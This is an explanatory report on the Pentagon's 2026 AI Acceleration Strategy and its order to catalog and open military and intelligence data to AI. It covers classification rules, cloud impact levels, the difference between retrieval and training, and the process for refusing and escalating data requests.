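# Opening US military and intelligence data to AI models under the Pentagon's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy

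## The January 2026 order and the background needed to follow it

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed services and defense agencies to open their data to artificial intelligence (AI). The order is one paragraph of the AI Acceleration Strategy, a broader plan to bring commercial AI models into combat, intelligence and office work across the Defense Department (the Pentagon). The order covers both unclassified and classified data, and Hegseth wanted intelligence data opened in a similar way.

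The strategy is a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) published as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. An executive order of 5 September 2025 made it a secondary title, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.

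Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors, describes the January memo as one of three coordinated memoranda of the same date. The other two reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices and restructured Advana, its main analytics system. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026), all three became public on Monday 12 January, when Hegseth announced the strategy in a speech at Starbase, the SpaceX launch site in Texas. A press release followed the same day.

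In the memo's data paragraph, Hegseth gave every component (a service, combatant command, defense agency or field activity) 30 days to hand over a catalog of the data it holds. He also authorized the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to direct the release of any department data "to cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines.

The order rests on Hegseth's claim, made in the memo, that two decades of military and intelligence operations have left the United States with combat-tested data that no other military can replicate. He repeated the claim at Starbase, in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, and officials shortened it to an "asymmetric edge" in the department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. None of the three texts supports it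 with an inventory of the data or a comparison with other countries. The claim is plausible, since few armed forces have operated so widely for so long, but it is less clear how much records of past campaigns would help a model in a war against a major power. Hegseth also conceded that the advantage was mostly potential, saying at Starbase that too much of the data sits "stranded" in the databases of individual programs, where operators and engineers cannot see it.

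### The strategy around the order

Data is one of five "foundational enablers" in the memo, alongside computing infrastructure, models, policies and talent. They support seven "pace-setting projects", three of which concern combat. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management, from campaign planning to the strike itself, and Ender's Foundry covers simulation. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", while Project Grant has the vaguer aim of making deterrence more dynamic. Of the remaining two, GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents lays the groundwork for using agents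 in office work. Each project has a single accountable leader and had to give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

Some of this timetable conflicts with the Pentagon's own procedures. Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that security approval for software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. To address such delays, Hegseth's memo set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. Further initiatives appear only in the memo's classified annexes.

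### Who carries it out

The CDAO enforces the data order. Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran whose appointment Hegseth announced at Starbase, heads the office. The Biden administration created it in late 2021 by merging several older bodies, including the Pentagon's AI center and the office of its chief data officer. At first it reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

That changed in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. Under the data order, a component that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, so the official who hears the dispute also oversees the office that made the request. Michael can settle the matter or pass it up to Feinberg. According to Hegseth's speech, persistent cases can end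 with staff losing their posts or a program losing its funding, within the limits of the law.

Intelligence data has its own line of authority. Hegseth made the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security, Brad Hansell, responsible for opening it and gave him the same 30 days to set up "exploitation pathways".

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) and promised that existing programs would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a September executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The reporter Brandi Vincent explains that it changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*,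 2026). She also found that the leadership page on the office's redesigned website listed only Stanley and a principal deputy, Andy Mapes, where earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known program. It is now harder for outsiders to establish who is responsible for what.

### Earlier attempts

Much of the data order revives a May 2021 memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). The memorandum set five rules known as the Data Decrees, the first of which treats all Pentagon data as a resource for the whole department. It also gave the chief data officer access to all of that data and the task of helping to resolve disputes over sharing it.

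Two years later, the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. It kept the principle of data as a common resource but left ownership with the people who produced the data. They would manage it as a "product" for others to use, with no central team in charge of everything. The department expected to overcome policy barriers largely through consensus, and it admitted that data quality and network infrastructure still needed work.

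Hegseth kept the catalogs and the decentralized storage but added ways to compel compliance: deadlines, a short time limit for refusals and an office that can order a release. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as the Pentagon's third on AI in four years and the data provision as a goal already four years old. According to the article, the new strategy has much in common with the 2023 one, which also called for quick adoption of commercial models. The fact that Hegseth had to demand catalogs again in 2026 suggests that compliance had been patchy. Some catalogs evidently existed, though, since he asked components for their "current" ones with any updates.

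### Classification, clearance and need to know

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification for US national security information, according to the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Controlled unclassified information is not classified, but law or policy requires agencies to protect it.

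Two other provisions of the executive order affect any plan to connect databases and use a model on them. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal a connection that no single item does. Anyone who summarizes classified material must also carry its markings over to the new document, so a summary that repeats Secret content is Secret too.

A clearance is the government's finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a certain level, but it does not give them access to every file at that level. The IT Law Wiki lists the executive order's three conditions for access as eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Need to know depends on the person's job, so an analyst with a Top Secret clearance who tracks submarines is not entitled to see a Top Secret file on informants in another part of the world.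 Whoever holds the file is responsible for checking that a person needs it before sharing it.

Agencies add another barrier by putting especially sensitive material, such as intelligence that would expose how they collected it, into separate compartments, each of which requires specific approval to access. Special access programs similarly restrict information about particularly sensitive weapons and operations. Two people with the same clearance may therefore be entitled to see quite different material.

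All of this assumes that a person holds the information and can review a request and refuse it. Software that answers thousands of people has to check each request automatically, using whatever labels the data carries. Hegseth's memo still requires a clearance but replaces "need to know" with "valid purpose", which it does not define.

### Networks and impact levels

The Pentagon keeps data of different sensitivity on separate networks. Unclassified work runs on NIPRNet, Secret work on SIPRNet, and Top Secret intelligence on JWICS. A file normally moves between these networks only through a controlled gateway that checks what is being transferred. Hegseth listed access to data across networks, known as "cross-domain" access, among the things he expects the CDAO to speed up.

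The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, uses a second scale for commercial cloud services, where most large AI models run. It sorts these services by "impact level", which combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that a breach or failure could cause. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 (the department merged the old levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels) and covers nothing above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

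| Impact level | What the cloud service may hold | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet or another approved connection |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection; data from unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet or another approved connection |
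| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or another approved circuit |
| 7 | Data above Secret | Outside DISA's guide |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a large step for a provider, which must dedicate an entire infrastructure to government work and keep it separate from its other customers. Level 6 is also the first level that allows classified data. GenAI.mil opened below that level in December 2025, and the CDAO describes its tools as certified for controlled unclassified information at level 5.

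In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks at levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* presents the agreements as support for the January strategy. Breaking Defense noted that officials did not specify when the models would be available on those networks, so the announcement is stronger evidence of permission and intent than of use.

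### Reading data and training on it

An AI model can use a database in two ways, with very different security consequences. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Developers set the weights during training, before anyone in the Pentagon uses the model.

In the simpler arrangement, called retrieval, the model's weights don't change. Suppose an analyst asks which ports a certain ship visited last year. Software searches the files the analyst has permission to open and copies the relevant passages into the model's input, next to the question. The model then uses them to answer. Copies of the passages may remain in chat logs, but the model doesn't retain them, so the next user starts without them. If someone deletes a report from the database, later searches will not find it. Permissions can work much as they do for people, provided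 the software checks them before it fetches anything.

In training, engineers run many examples through the model and adjust its weights slightly after each batch, so that its output comes closer to what the examples contain. They can do this from scratch or, far more cheaply, by continuing to train a finished model on new material, which is called fine-tuning. The data then influences the model's answers even when the model is not reading the original files. Some of the content may stay in the weights, and the model may repeat it when asked the right question. There is no simple way to remove a single report from the weights, and they cannot be sorted by compartment. A model trained on Secret reports therefore needs to be protected as Secret, and anyone who uses it may receive information from those reports.

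Training also places more requirements on the data. Courtney gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar recordings, which is useless to the Army until someone retrains it on Army data. If the Army's data has different labels, formats or access restrictions, the retraining fails. Courtney credits the January memo with making data easier to find, but a catalog does not give the services common labels and formats.

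The memo does not specify which of the two uses Hegseth meant, and his term, "AI exploitation", is broad enough to cover both. Defense One took it to mean that components must make their data available for AI training and analysis, but the public text contains no explicit instruction to train models on the department's data. It is not known whether the classified annexes contain one.

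## Which data the order covers

As written, Hegseth's January order covers all the data the Pentagon holds and exempts no type of record. Components must list their data at every classification level, and the CDAO can direct the release of any of it. Three days later, at Starbase, Hegseth described the order as covering "all appropriate data", which sounds narrower, and included "mission systems", a term that is not in the memo. He defined neither term, so what the order covers in practice depends on who decides what is appropriate.

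### The memo and the speech

The phrase "all appropriate data" comes from the Department of War's official transcript of the speech. Hegseth said that the CDAO would make this data "available across federated IT systems for AI exploitation". Federated systems stay separate but can exchange data. The department also posted a 45-minute recording, Howe's *Hegseth Speaks During Arsenal of Freedom Stop at SpaceX Facility* (2026).

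The Department of War's published version of the memo does not contain the phrase. It requires catalogs of "system interfaces, data assets, and access mechanisms across all classification levels".

The speech calls for all data to be made available unless it isn't "appropriate." The memo requires offices to list all their data, but they release it later, when the CDAO directs them to for particular users. For example, if a Navy office runs a database of sonar contacts, the memo requires it to list the database and explain how other software can reach it, but the office can wait for a request before handing over the contents. Under the speech, it should already be opening the database to AI tools, unless the contacts are inappropriate. The memo probably carries more weight in a dispute, since it is the signed order and Hegseth addressed it to the commanders and agency heads who have to comply,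 but the speech is better evidence of what he wanted.

Mission systems, such as sensors, weapons and command networks, support operations directly. The memo's "system interfaces" could easily include them, so Hegseth may only have been making the point explicit at Starbase. Even so, including them is the order's biggest departure from earlier practice. In the 2021 memorandum that created the Data Decrees, the Department of Defense made Advana the platform for senior leaders' decisions and for tracking the department's "business health", and dealt with data for joint operations separately.

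Hegseth also went further than the 2021 memorandum by writing that it mandates catalogs across all classification levels. The memorandum does not mention classification, but its first decree applies to "all DoD data", which would ordinarily include classified data, so his reading is defensible. In 2021, an office could also have defended leaving its classified systems out of the catalog, but Hegseth's order rules that out.

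News coverage blurred the differences between the two texts. The Pentagon's own news story, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, left out "appropriate" and said that "all that data will be unlocked". KRGV's *Hegseth calls for use of AI in Defense Department during Starbase visit* kept "appropriate" but changed Hegseth's "our intelligence enterprise" to "intelligence databases". Defense One wrote that components must make their data "centrally available", although federated catalogs leave the data where it is.

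### What "appropriate" could mean

The most cautious reading is that data is "appropriate" if the law and security rules allow its release. Hegseth's texts give this some support. The memo requires releases to be "consistent with security guidelines", and in the speech he said that the department would employ AI within the laws governing its activities. But he did not identify the guidelines. Under this reading, more data can become appropriate whenever the Barrier Removal Board waives a rule, without any action by Congress.

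Hegseth could also have meant data that is useful for AI. He said twice in the speech that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and some of the Pentagon's data is poor. In its data strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, blames human data-entry errors for far-reaching problems, particularly in personnel records. If Hegseth meant useful data, the order would exclude records with such errors until someone corrected them. But he never told components to filter for quality, and it is often hard to know whether data will help a model before trying it.

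The third possibility is that data is appropriate when the CDAO asks for it. This comes closest to the memo's procedure, which requires the data's holder to justify a refusal but does not require the CDAO to show that its request was appropriate. This definition is circular, but it may describe what happens in practice, with the CDAO deciding what is appropriate within the limits set by statute.

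The services also make choices about their data before the CDAO sees any of it. On 2 December 2026 the Marine Corps issued a directive on managing its data, as Harper (2026) reports in *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*. It creates "data stewards", who must make "approved authoritative data sets" easy to find and use on shared platforms. Much like "appropriate" in Hegseth's speech, "approved" leaves room for judgment, so someone in the Marine Corps must choose which data goes forward.

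### The kinds of data

Hegseth did not list types of data in either text. Only intelligence has its own sentence. Other types can only be inferred from general phrases, such as "mission systems" and "combat-proven operational data", and from the projects the data is supposed to support. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of data | Example | Status in the memo and speech |
|---|---|---|
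| Sensor and drone video | Six hours of footage of a road from a drone circling above it | Implied by "mission systems" |
| Maintenance and logistics records | Every part that mechanics replaced on a helicopter, with dates and flight hours | Implied if "mission systems" include logistics |
| Command and control logs | Time-stamped orders and unit positions from a headquarters during a strike | Implied by "mission systems" and the Agent Network project |
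| After-action reports | A company commander's account of an ambush and its lessons | Implied by "combat-proven operational data" |
| Personnel files | A sergeant's postings, evaluations and Social Security number | Left open |
| Medical files | Scans and treatment notes for a blast injury | Left open |
| Financial records | A payment matched to a contractor's invoice | Left open, but another memo of the same date deals with them |
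| Intelligence reports | An assessment of a new foreign missile | Named, as "intelligence data" |
| Raw intercepts | A recording of a call between two foreign officers | Not named separately, but "intelligence data" is broad enough |

The case is strongest for operational data. Engineers would probably need records of past orders and their results to build or test Agent Network's battle-management agents. Ender's Foundry, the simulation project, needs data on how real forces and weapons behaved. Some operational data already reaches AI software. Vincent describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as a platform for command and control, battlefield awareness and combining intelligence from many sources. In June 2026 the Marine Corps extended its use of Maven with an AI tool for operational reporting, according to Terrill's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026).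 But Maven is older than the January memo, so its growth is weak evidence that the order opened any data.

The 9 January memo on Advana adds financial data. It created a separate financial management team to help the department pass audits of its working capital fund for fiscal year 2027 and of the whole department for fiscal year 2028. Holland & Knight expects acquisition, logistics and readiness data to become priorities as well. Readiness data records whether a unit has the people, equipment and training to deploy.

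Personnel and medical files are the hardest to classify as covered or not covered by the order. Taken literally, the power to release "any DoW data" includes them, and Enterprise Agents, the project for office work, could hardly automate promotions or transfers without personnel records. Yet Hegseth's argument for the order was about combat experience, which has little to do with dental records, and privacy and health laws apply to many of these files. A data breach also gives those who hold the files a practical reason for caution. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that unauthorized users had gained access to files containing service members' personal information.

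The term "intelligence data" ordinarily covers both intelligence reports and raw intercepts. A report contains only what an analyst decided was important, while an intercept contains whatever the people on the line said, including things about bystanders and sometimes about Americans. If "appropriate" limits which intelligence data can be opened, the limit would probably separate reports from raw intercepts, but Hegseth did not make that distinction.

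It is also unclear which data counts as the department's own. Contractors build most weapons and often maintain them, and a contract may leave the company with rights over technical data that the weapon's users need. The memo tells program managers who buy AI systems to make sure the interfaces and their documentation are open enough for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's help. Holland & Knight expects this to pressure vendors to reveal how they organize their data, and advises them to settle which rights they are keeping. Hegseth did not claim the contractors' data in either text. But he complained at Starbase that the department's data was invisible to "operators, engineers and industry", so he evidently wanted companies to use it too.

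The Marine Corps directive divides the service's data into 26 domains, including aviation, intelligence, geospatial information, and weather and oceanography. It also requires all the service's programs of record (formally established programs) and systems of record (official databases) to connect to two shared data platforms. Whether a database is covered therefore depends on its official status, not the kind of information it holds.

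### The intelligence clause

Hegseth's memo covers intelligence in a single sentence, which requires "parallel treatment" for intelligence data and "exploitation pathways" that Hansell, the under secretary for intelligence, had to set up by 8 February 2026.

The memo defines neither phrase. Intelligence officers use "exploitation" to mean getting usable information out of what they have collected, for instance by translating a captured document or finding the vehicles in a satellite image. An exploitation pathway is therefore probably the set of permissions and technical connections that lets people and software use a collection of data. It is not publicly known which pathways Hansell set up or whether he met the deadline.

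"Parallel treatment" could mean the same rules for intelligence data as for other data, or a separate process run alongside the main one. Hegseth's words at Starbase, "the same treatment", suggest identical rules, but he gave the job to Hansell, which points to a separate process. The memo also does not say whether the intelligence agencies should send their catalogs to the CDAO, like other components, or to Hansell.

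The most consequential question is whether the CDAO can order an intelligence agency to release data. Its authority under the memo extends to "any DoW data", and the Pentagon's intelligence agencies are part of the department. But putting Hansell in charge would make little sense if another office could bypass him. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic named Dalton reads the authority more broadly, arguing that the memo effectively ends data ownership inside the department.

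Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language for contracts under which the department buys AI services. Dalton reads this as possibly letting a contractor use intelligence data for any lawful purpose, which looks mistaken. In the memo, the instruction follows a demand for models whose usage policies do not limit lawful military applications, so it seems to concern what the Pentagon may do with a company's model. Dalton's other point is harder to answer. If officials outside an intelligence agency can overrule its refusal to share data, it is unclear what the agency's ownership of that data means.

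The CDAO also had its own intelligence role. Before the office changed its name, its leadership page listed Rob Malpass as deputy for the "Intelligence Mission Area". The title shows that Hansell's staff were not the only ones working on intelligence, but it does not show whether Malpass had any say over the release of intelligence data.

Four large intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes imagery and makes maps. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates spy satellites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign militaries and runs human sources. The military services also have their own intelligence branches. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is independent of the department, so Hegseth's order cannot open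 its files. But copies of CIA reports circulate on Pentagon networks, and the memo leaves unclear whether those copies count as the department's data.

Hegseth was clearer about what he wanted the intelligence for. In the speech he mentioned developing new military capabilities as well as gaining an advantage in operations. This fits Open Arsenal, the project for turning technical intelligence into weapons. For example, if analysts worked out how a foreign radar switches frequencies, engineers could use that to design a jammer. Today those engineers may not know the analysis exists.

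### Title 10 and Title 50

Hegseth blamed part of the problem on "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes". In government slang, a stovepipe is an organization that passes information up to its leaders but not across to other organizations. Titles 10 and 50 are parts of the US Code, the official compilation of federal laws, which is arranged by subject.

Title 10 contains the laws on the armed forces, including the Secretary of Defense's authority over the department and the chain of command for military operations. Title 50 covers war and national defense more generally. It contains the rules for covert action and the National Security Act of 1947, which is the basis for much of the present intelligence system. Officials therefore use "Title 10" as shorthand for military operations and "Title 50" for intelligence work, although the actual division is less tidy. Hegseth has powers under both because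 several of the largest intelligence agencies belong to his department.

Similar data can fall under either Title 10 or Title 50. Suppose two drones of the same model film the same port. One is flying for a naval commander who is planning an operation, so its video would ordinarily count as Title 10 data. The other is collecting for a national intelligence requirement, so its video would usually count as Title 50 data. An engineer training software to recognize ships would want both recordings, but they may have different managers, budgets and access rules, and different committees in Congress oversee the work.

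The titles mostly divide authority, money and oversight. They contain no general ban on sharing between the two sides, though particular statutes restrict how agencies may collect and use some information. Hegseth can remove barriers that come from the department's own policies and habits, but not those set by statute. Some powers over intelligence also belong to the Director of National Intelligence, who is outside the Pentagon.

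The Air Force still applies the division. Its strategy excludes "intelligence production data" and systems that belong to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that the Director of National Intelligence oversees. It cites section 3024 of Title 50, which sets out the director's responsibilities. The strategy came out on 20 April 2026, more than three months after the January memo. The Department of the Air Force's announcement, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, describes it as directly aligned with Hegseth's AI strategy. Air Force officials evidently did not think that his intelligence clause had put this data under the service's control.

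The Marine Corps, by contrast, includes intelligence among its 26 domains and has put its deputy commandant for information in charge of that domain. The two positions are compatible if the domain contains only intelligence that the service produces for its own commanders, but not if it also includes national intelligence.

### The pending data strategy and the classified annex

An official definition of "appropriate" is most likely to appear in a document that the Air Force calls the 2026 Data Strategy for the Department of War. The Air Force described it as "pending" in April and had checked its own strategy against a draft. The department does not appear to have published the final version by early December 2026.

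Until it does, the Air Force's strategy is the most detailed public account of what a service thinks it has to open. Apart from the intelligence exclusion, it covers all the data that the Air Force and Space Force generate and manage, in any format, from financial transactions and call records to images, video and sound recordings. It also covers every level from unclassified to Top Secret and expressly includes special access programs. Hegseth's memo does not mention those programs, and "all classification levels" need not include them, since they add restrictions on top of a classification.

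The Air Force is stricter than Hegseth about who may see the data. Its planned catalog would show users what exists "in accordance with need-to-know security requirements". Need-to-know is the older test, which Hegseth's memo replaced with "valid purpose". The strategy also lists AI models as consumers of data, alongside analysts and decision-makers. Hegseth authorized release only to "cleared users", and only people hold clearances. On a strict reading of the memo, the CDAO releases data to a cleared person, who may use a model on it, but the model has no access rights of its own.

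The memo's classified annexes limit what outsiders can conclude from these documents. The annexes contain special initiatives, so they are an unlikely place for a general definition of "appropriate". But an initiative could easily name particular databases or agencies to open first, or exempt some of them. Data that the public memo doesn't mention may still be open to AI under an annex.

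## How data is listed, requested and released

The component that holds a database first puts it on a list. When a new user requests the data, the component either releases it or justifies its refusal to more senior officials.

### The Data Decrees

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the decrees that Hegseth revived on 5 May 2021. As the Department of Defense published them, they require components to:

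1. share data as widely as possible and maximize the rights to use it, since all of it is "an enterprise resource";
2. publish their data in a federated catalog, with common specifications for the interfaces that reach it;
3. give their systems automated interfaces that outside software can read, using standard technology that no single company owns;
4. store data in a form that does not depend on particular hardware or software;
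5. follow good industry practice on authentication, access control, encryption and monitoring.

An automated interface, usually called an API, lets one program request data from another. If a spare-parts database is listed in the catalog but has no API, it is of little use to an AI tool because someone has to export the records by hand. The fifth decree makes security part of the data-sharing policy, so a component that refuses a request on security grounds can also claim to be following the decrees.

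Hicks gave her staff deadlines for status reports and plans, but she set no deadline for components to publish their catalogs and no penalty for failing to do so. The chief data officer could only "facilitate" a settlement of other people's disputes.

The Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024) is the fullest public account of what followed. The board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, spent 90 days consulting almost 100 of the department's data leaders, along with people from industry and universities. It found the decrees "difficult to operationalize" and blamed unfocused implementation. The decrees had helped centralize data management, but too many systems used near the front line still had no API. Most components lacked a unified approach to access, and some users relied on personal connections to get data. The board also reported, citing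 one anonymous interview, that the Postal Service was sometimes the fastest way to move large amounts of data.

The board thought the department had enough data strategies. It wanted senior leaders to enforce them and to cut programs and personnel that were not delivering reform. Hegseth's order follows that advice closely and repeats the board's complaint about "data hoarding" from two years earlier.

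### The 30-day catalogs

Hegseth gave components until 8 February 2026 to send their catalogs to the CDAO. For a database of engine readings, the entry on the data might list vibration and temperature measurements for one type of aircraft since 2015. The entry on interfaces would describe how other software can query the database, and the entry on access would describe which account or approval a user needs. Without the access entry, a user would know that the data exists but not how to get it, and would again have to rely on personal connections.

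The deadline was easier to meet than it sounds because Hegseth asked only for current catalogs in the memo that the Department of War published. A component that had listed half its databases could comply by submitting that partial list. The memo contains no common format or test of completeness, and it does not require anyone to check a catalog against the systems a component runs.

Keeping a catalog accurate also takes staff. The Defense Innovation Board quoted an anonymous military strategist who doubted that the department was ready to hire enough data stewards, curators and architects to make shared data trustworthy. The memo orders components to plan for hiring AI talent, but it does not mention these jobs.

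### Requests and refusals

Once data is listed, the CDAO has two ways to get it. It can request the data, in which case the component may refuse and give reasons, or it can use its new authority to direct the release. It is unclear from the memo whether the CDAO must make a request first and order a release only if the component's reasons for refusing are poor, or whether it can skip the request. It is also unclear whether the CDAO can order a release while more senior officials are still considering a refusal.

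The seven-day rule is narrower in the memo than in Hegseth's Starbase speech. The memo applies it to denials of "CDAO data requests", which most naturally means the CDAO's own requests. In the Department of War's transcript of the speech, Hegseth applied it to "data access requests" in general. If the memo governs, an engineer elsewhere in the department whose request is denied has no right to an explanation until the CDAO takes up the case.

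Under the memo, Michael reviews the refusals and must either "remediate" them or pass them to Feinberg. Read literally, this does not allow him to accept a refusal. That option must be implied, since otherwise there would be little point in asking for a justification, but the wording shows that Hegseth expected refusals to be overturned. Neither Michael nor Feinberg has a deadline.

The component has no deadline for its first answer either. The seven-day rule applies only to denials, so it doesn't cover an office that never replies, or one that agrees and then takes months to deliver. Hegseth may have had such cases in mind when he said at Starbase that "persistent barriers" to access would go to Feinberg.

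The memo also leaves out the chief data officer, whom Hicks had given a role in these disputes. GovCIO's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* reports that the post has gone to Gavin Kliger, but it is not clear whether he has any say when a component refuses a data request.

The CDAO's place in the hierarchy affects how much weight its requests carry. Some analysts warned in 2025 that moving the office below the Deputy Secretary would reduce its influence, but in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Stanley's deputy Andy Mapes argued that it could move much faster under the chief technology officer. Both could be true for data disputes, because the CDAO no longer reports directly to Feinberg but now has a superior with a formal role in overcoming refusals.

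### A hypothetical request

In this invented example, a team in a Pentagon research office is building a tool that predicts when aircraft parts will fail. It wants five years of sensor records for a fleet of transport planes, and the service that flies the planes does not want to share the records. Single readings are harmless, but the full set would show how many planes can fly on a given day and which part grounds them most often. The dates in this table are also invented, but the deadlines are those in the memo.

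| Date in 2026 | What happens | Who has to justify what |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The team finds the records in the service's catalog and asks the program office for them | The team must show that it has clearances and a valid purpose |
| Monday 9 March | The program office refuses | Under the memo, nobody; under the speech, the office must report the refusal |
| Wednesday 11 March | The CDAO agrees to request the records itself | The team must persuade the CDAO that the request is worth making |
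| Monday 16 March | The service refuses the CDAO | The seven days begin |
| Monday 23 March | The service sends its reasons to Michael on the last day allowed | The service must justify withholding the records |
| No deadline | Michael settles the matter or sends it to Feinberg | Neither has to publish reasons |

Before January 2026, the matter would probably have ended on 9 March unless the team had a powerful ally. The chief data officer could have tried to mediate, but the service would not have had to explain itself by any particular date. Now the team still has to make a case at the start, but the service must defend its position to a senior official outside its chain of command. If it does nothing after refusing, it breaches the order.

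The memo sets no standard for what counts as a good enough reason, so that burden could be heavy or light. Michael could demand proof that the release would cause specific harm, or accept a reasonable concern about what the combined records reveal. A compromise would often be best. The service could, for example, remove the aircraft's identifying numbers or hand over only records more than a year old. The team could still train or test its tool on the altered or older records, and a foreign intelligence service that stole them would learn less about the fleet's current condition.

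### The Barrier Removal Board

Suppose instead that the service had refused because one of its own regulations requires a lengthy security review before anyone can copy fleet-wide records. Michael could then turn to the Barrier Removal Board, which he must set up under the memo and which can waive non-statutory rules. Data sharing is first on Hegseth's list of areas with "blockers" to eliminate. If the board waived the regulation, the service would no longer have that reason to refuse. Which requirements count as non-statutory is a legal question, but many of the department's everyday security and approval procedures are its own rules.

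Michael therefore hears refusals of his own office's requests and is also in charge of the board that can remove the rules behind them. He presented this kind of concentration as a strength in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), telling a House subcommittee in May that bringing the CDAO and other innovation offices under him would stop internal bureaucracy from holding up promising technologies. It should make decisions faster, but a service with a sound objection has no neutral official to hear it before the case reaches Feinberg, and Michael decides which cases reach Feinberg.

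There is little public information on how the board works. The memo does not name its members or require it to publish its waivers. Procurement-law specialist Jessica Tillipman noted that the memo also does not mention compensating controls, the substitute protections an agency uses when it waives a rule (WashingtonExec, 2026). For example, if the board waived the review of the fleet records, it could require the CDAO to log every search of them and limit bulk downloads. The memo neither prohibits nor requires such conditions.

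The idea has been tried before. In *Hegseth at Starbase*, the pseudonymous Navy commentator CDR Salamander recalls serving on a "Barrier Removal Team" in the mid-2000s, during Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's drive to transform the military. He largely welcomes Hegseth's program and its emphasis on accountability, but thinks Rumsfeld's drive produced poor results, especially for the Navy. He doesn't say what his team achieved, so his account is more a reason for caution than evidence that the new board will fail.

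### Penalties for "data hoarding"

At Starbase, Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk" and left it to Feinberg to reassign or dismiss staff or withhold funds in persistent cases. The published memo contains none of these penalties. The closest rule bases future AI funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission, neither of which is directly connected to sharing data.

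The threat could still change behavior even if no one carries it out. In the Pentagon's news story on the speech, Lopez described the aim as "eliminating naysayers", people whose work puts barriers in the way of those trying to speed AI to the battlefield. Putting up such barriers is a large part of some officials' jobs. A security reviewer who finds a problem with the fleet records has to decide whether to report it, knowing that Hegseth has told people who block progress to work somewhere else.

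Hegseth announced no matching penalty for releasing too much, but other rules already punish unauthorized disclosure of classified information. An official with a sensitive database now faces risks whether they release the data or withhold it. Their safest course may be to get a written order from the CDAO and comply with it. That would move responsibility to the central office, arguably where Hegseth wants it, but it would also discourage the people who know the data best from raising doubts.

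### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a model behave as its developers and users intend, and on that reading Hegseth was accepting models that sometimes do not. In government offices, the word can also mean that everyone concerned has agreed on a plan. The speech supports the second reading, because Hegseth made the same point there after complaining about committee cycles that last months or years. He did not define the word in either text, and he may have meant both.

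In the same memo, Hegseth told officials to approach risk tradeoffs, "equities" and other "subjective questions" as if the country were at war. In government usage, an equity is an agency's stake in a decision, such as an intelligence agency's interest in hiding how it obtained a report. Many refusals to share data are based on such equities. By calling them subjective, Hegseth signaled that Michael should give them less weight than the service or agency would.

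His argument is strongest where delay causes identifiable harm. If a prediction tool arrives a year late, crews fly for another year with parts that it would have flagged. The memo applies the same presumption where a mistake would be permanent, but his argument is weaker there. A delayed release can still go ahead later, but nobody can take back a database once a foreign government has copied it.

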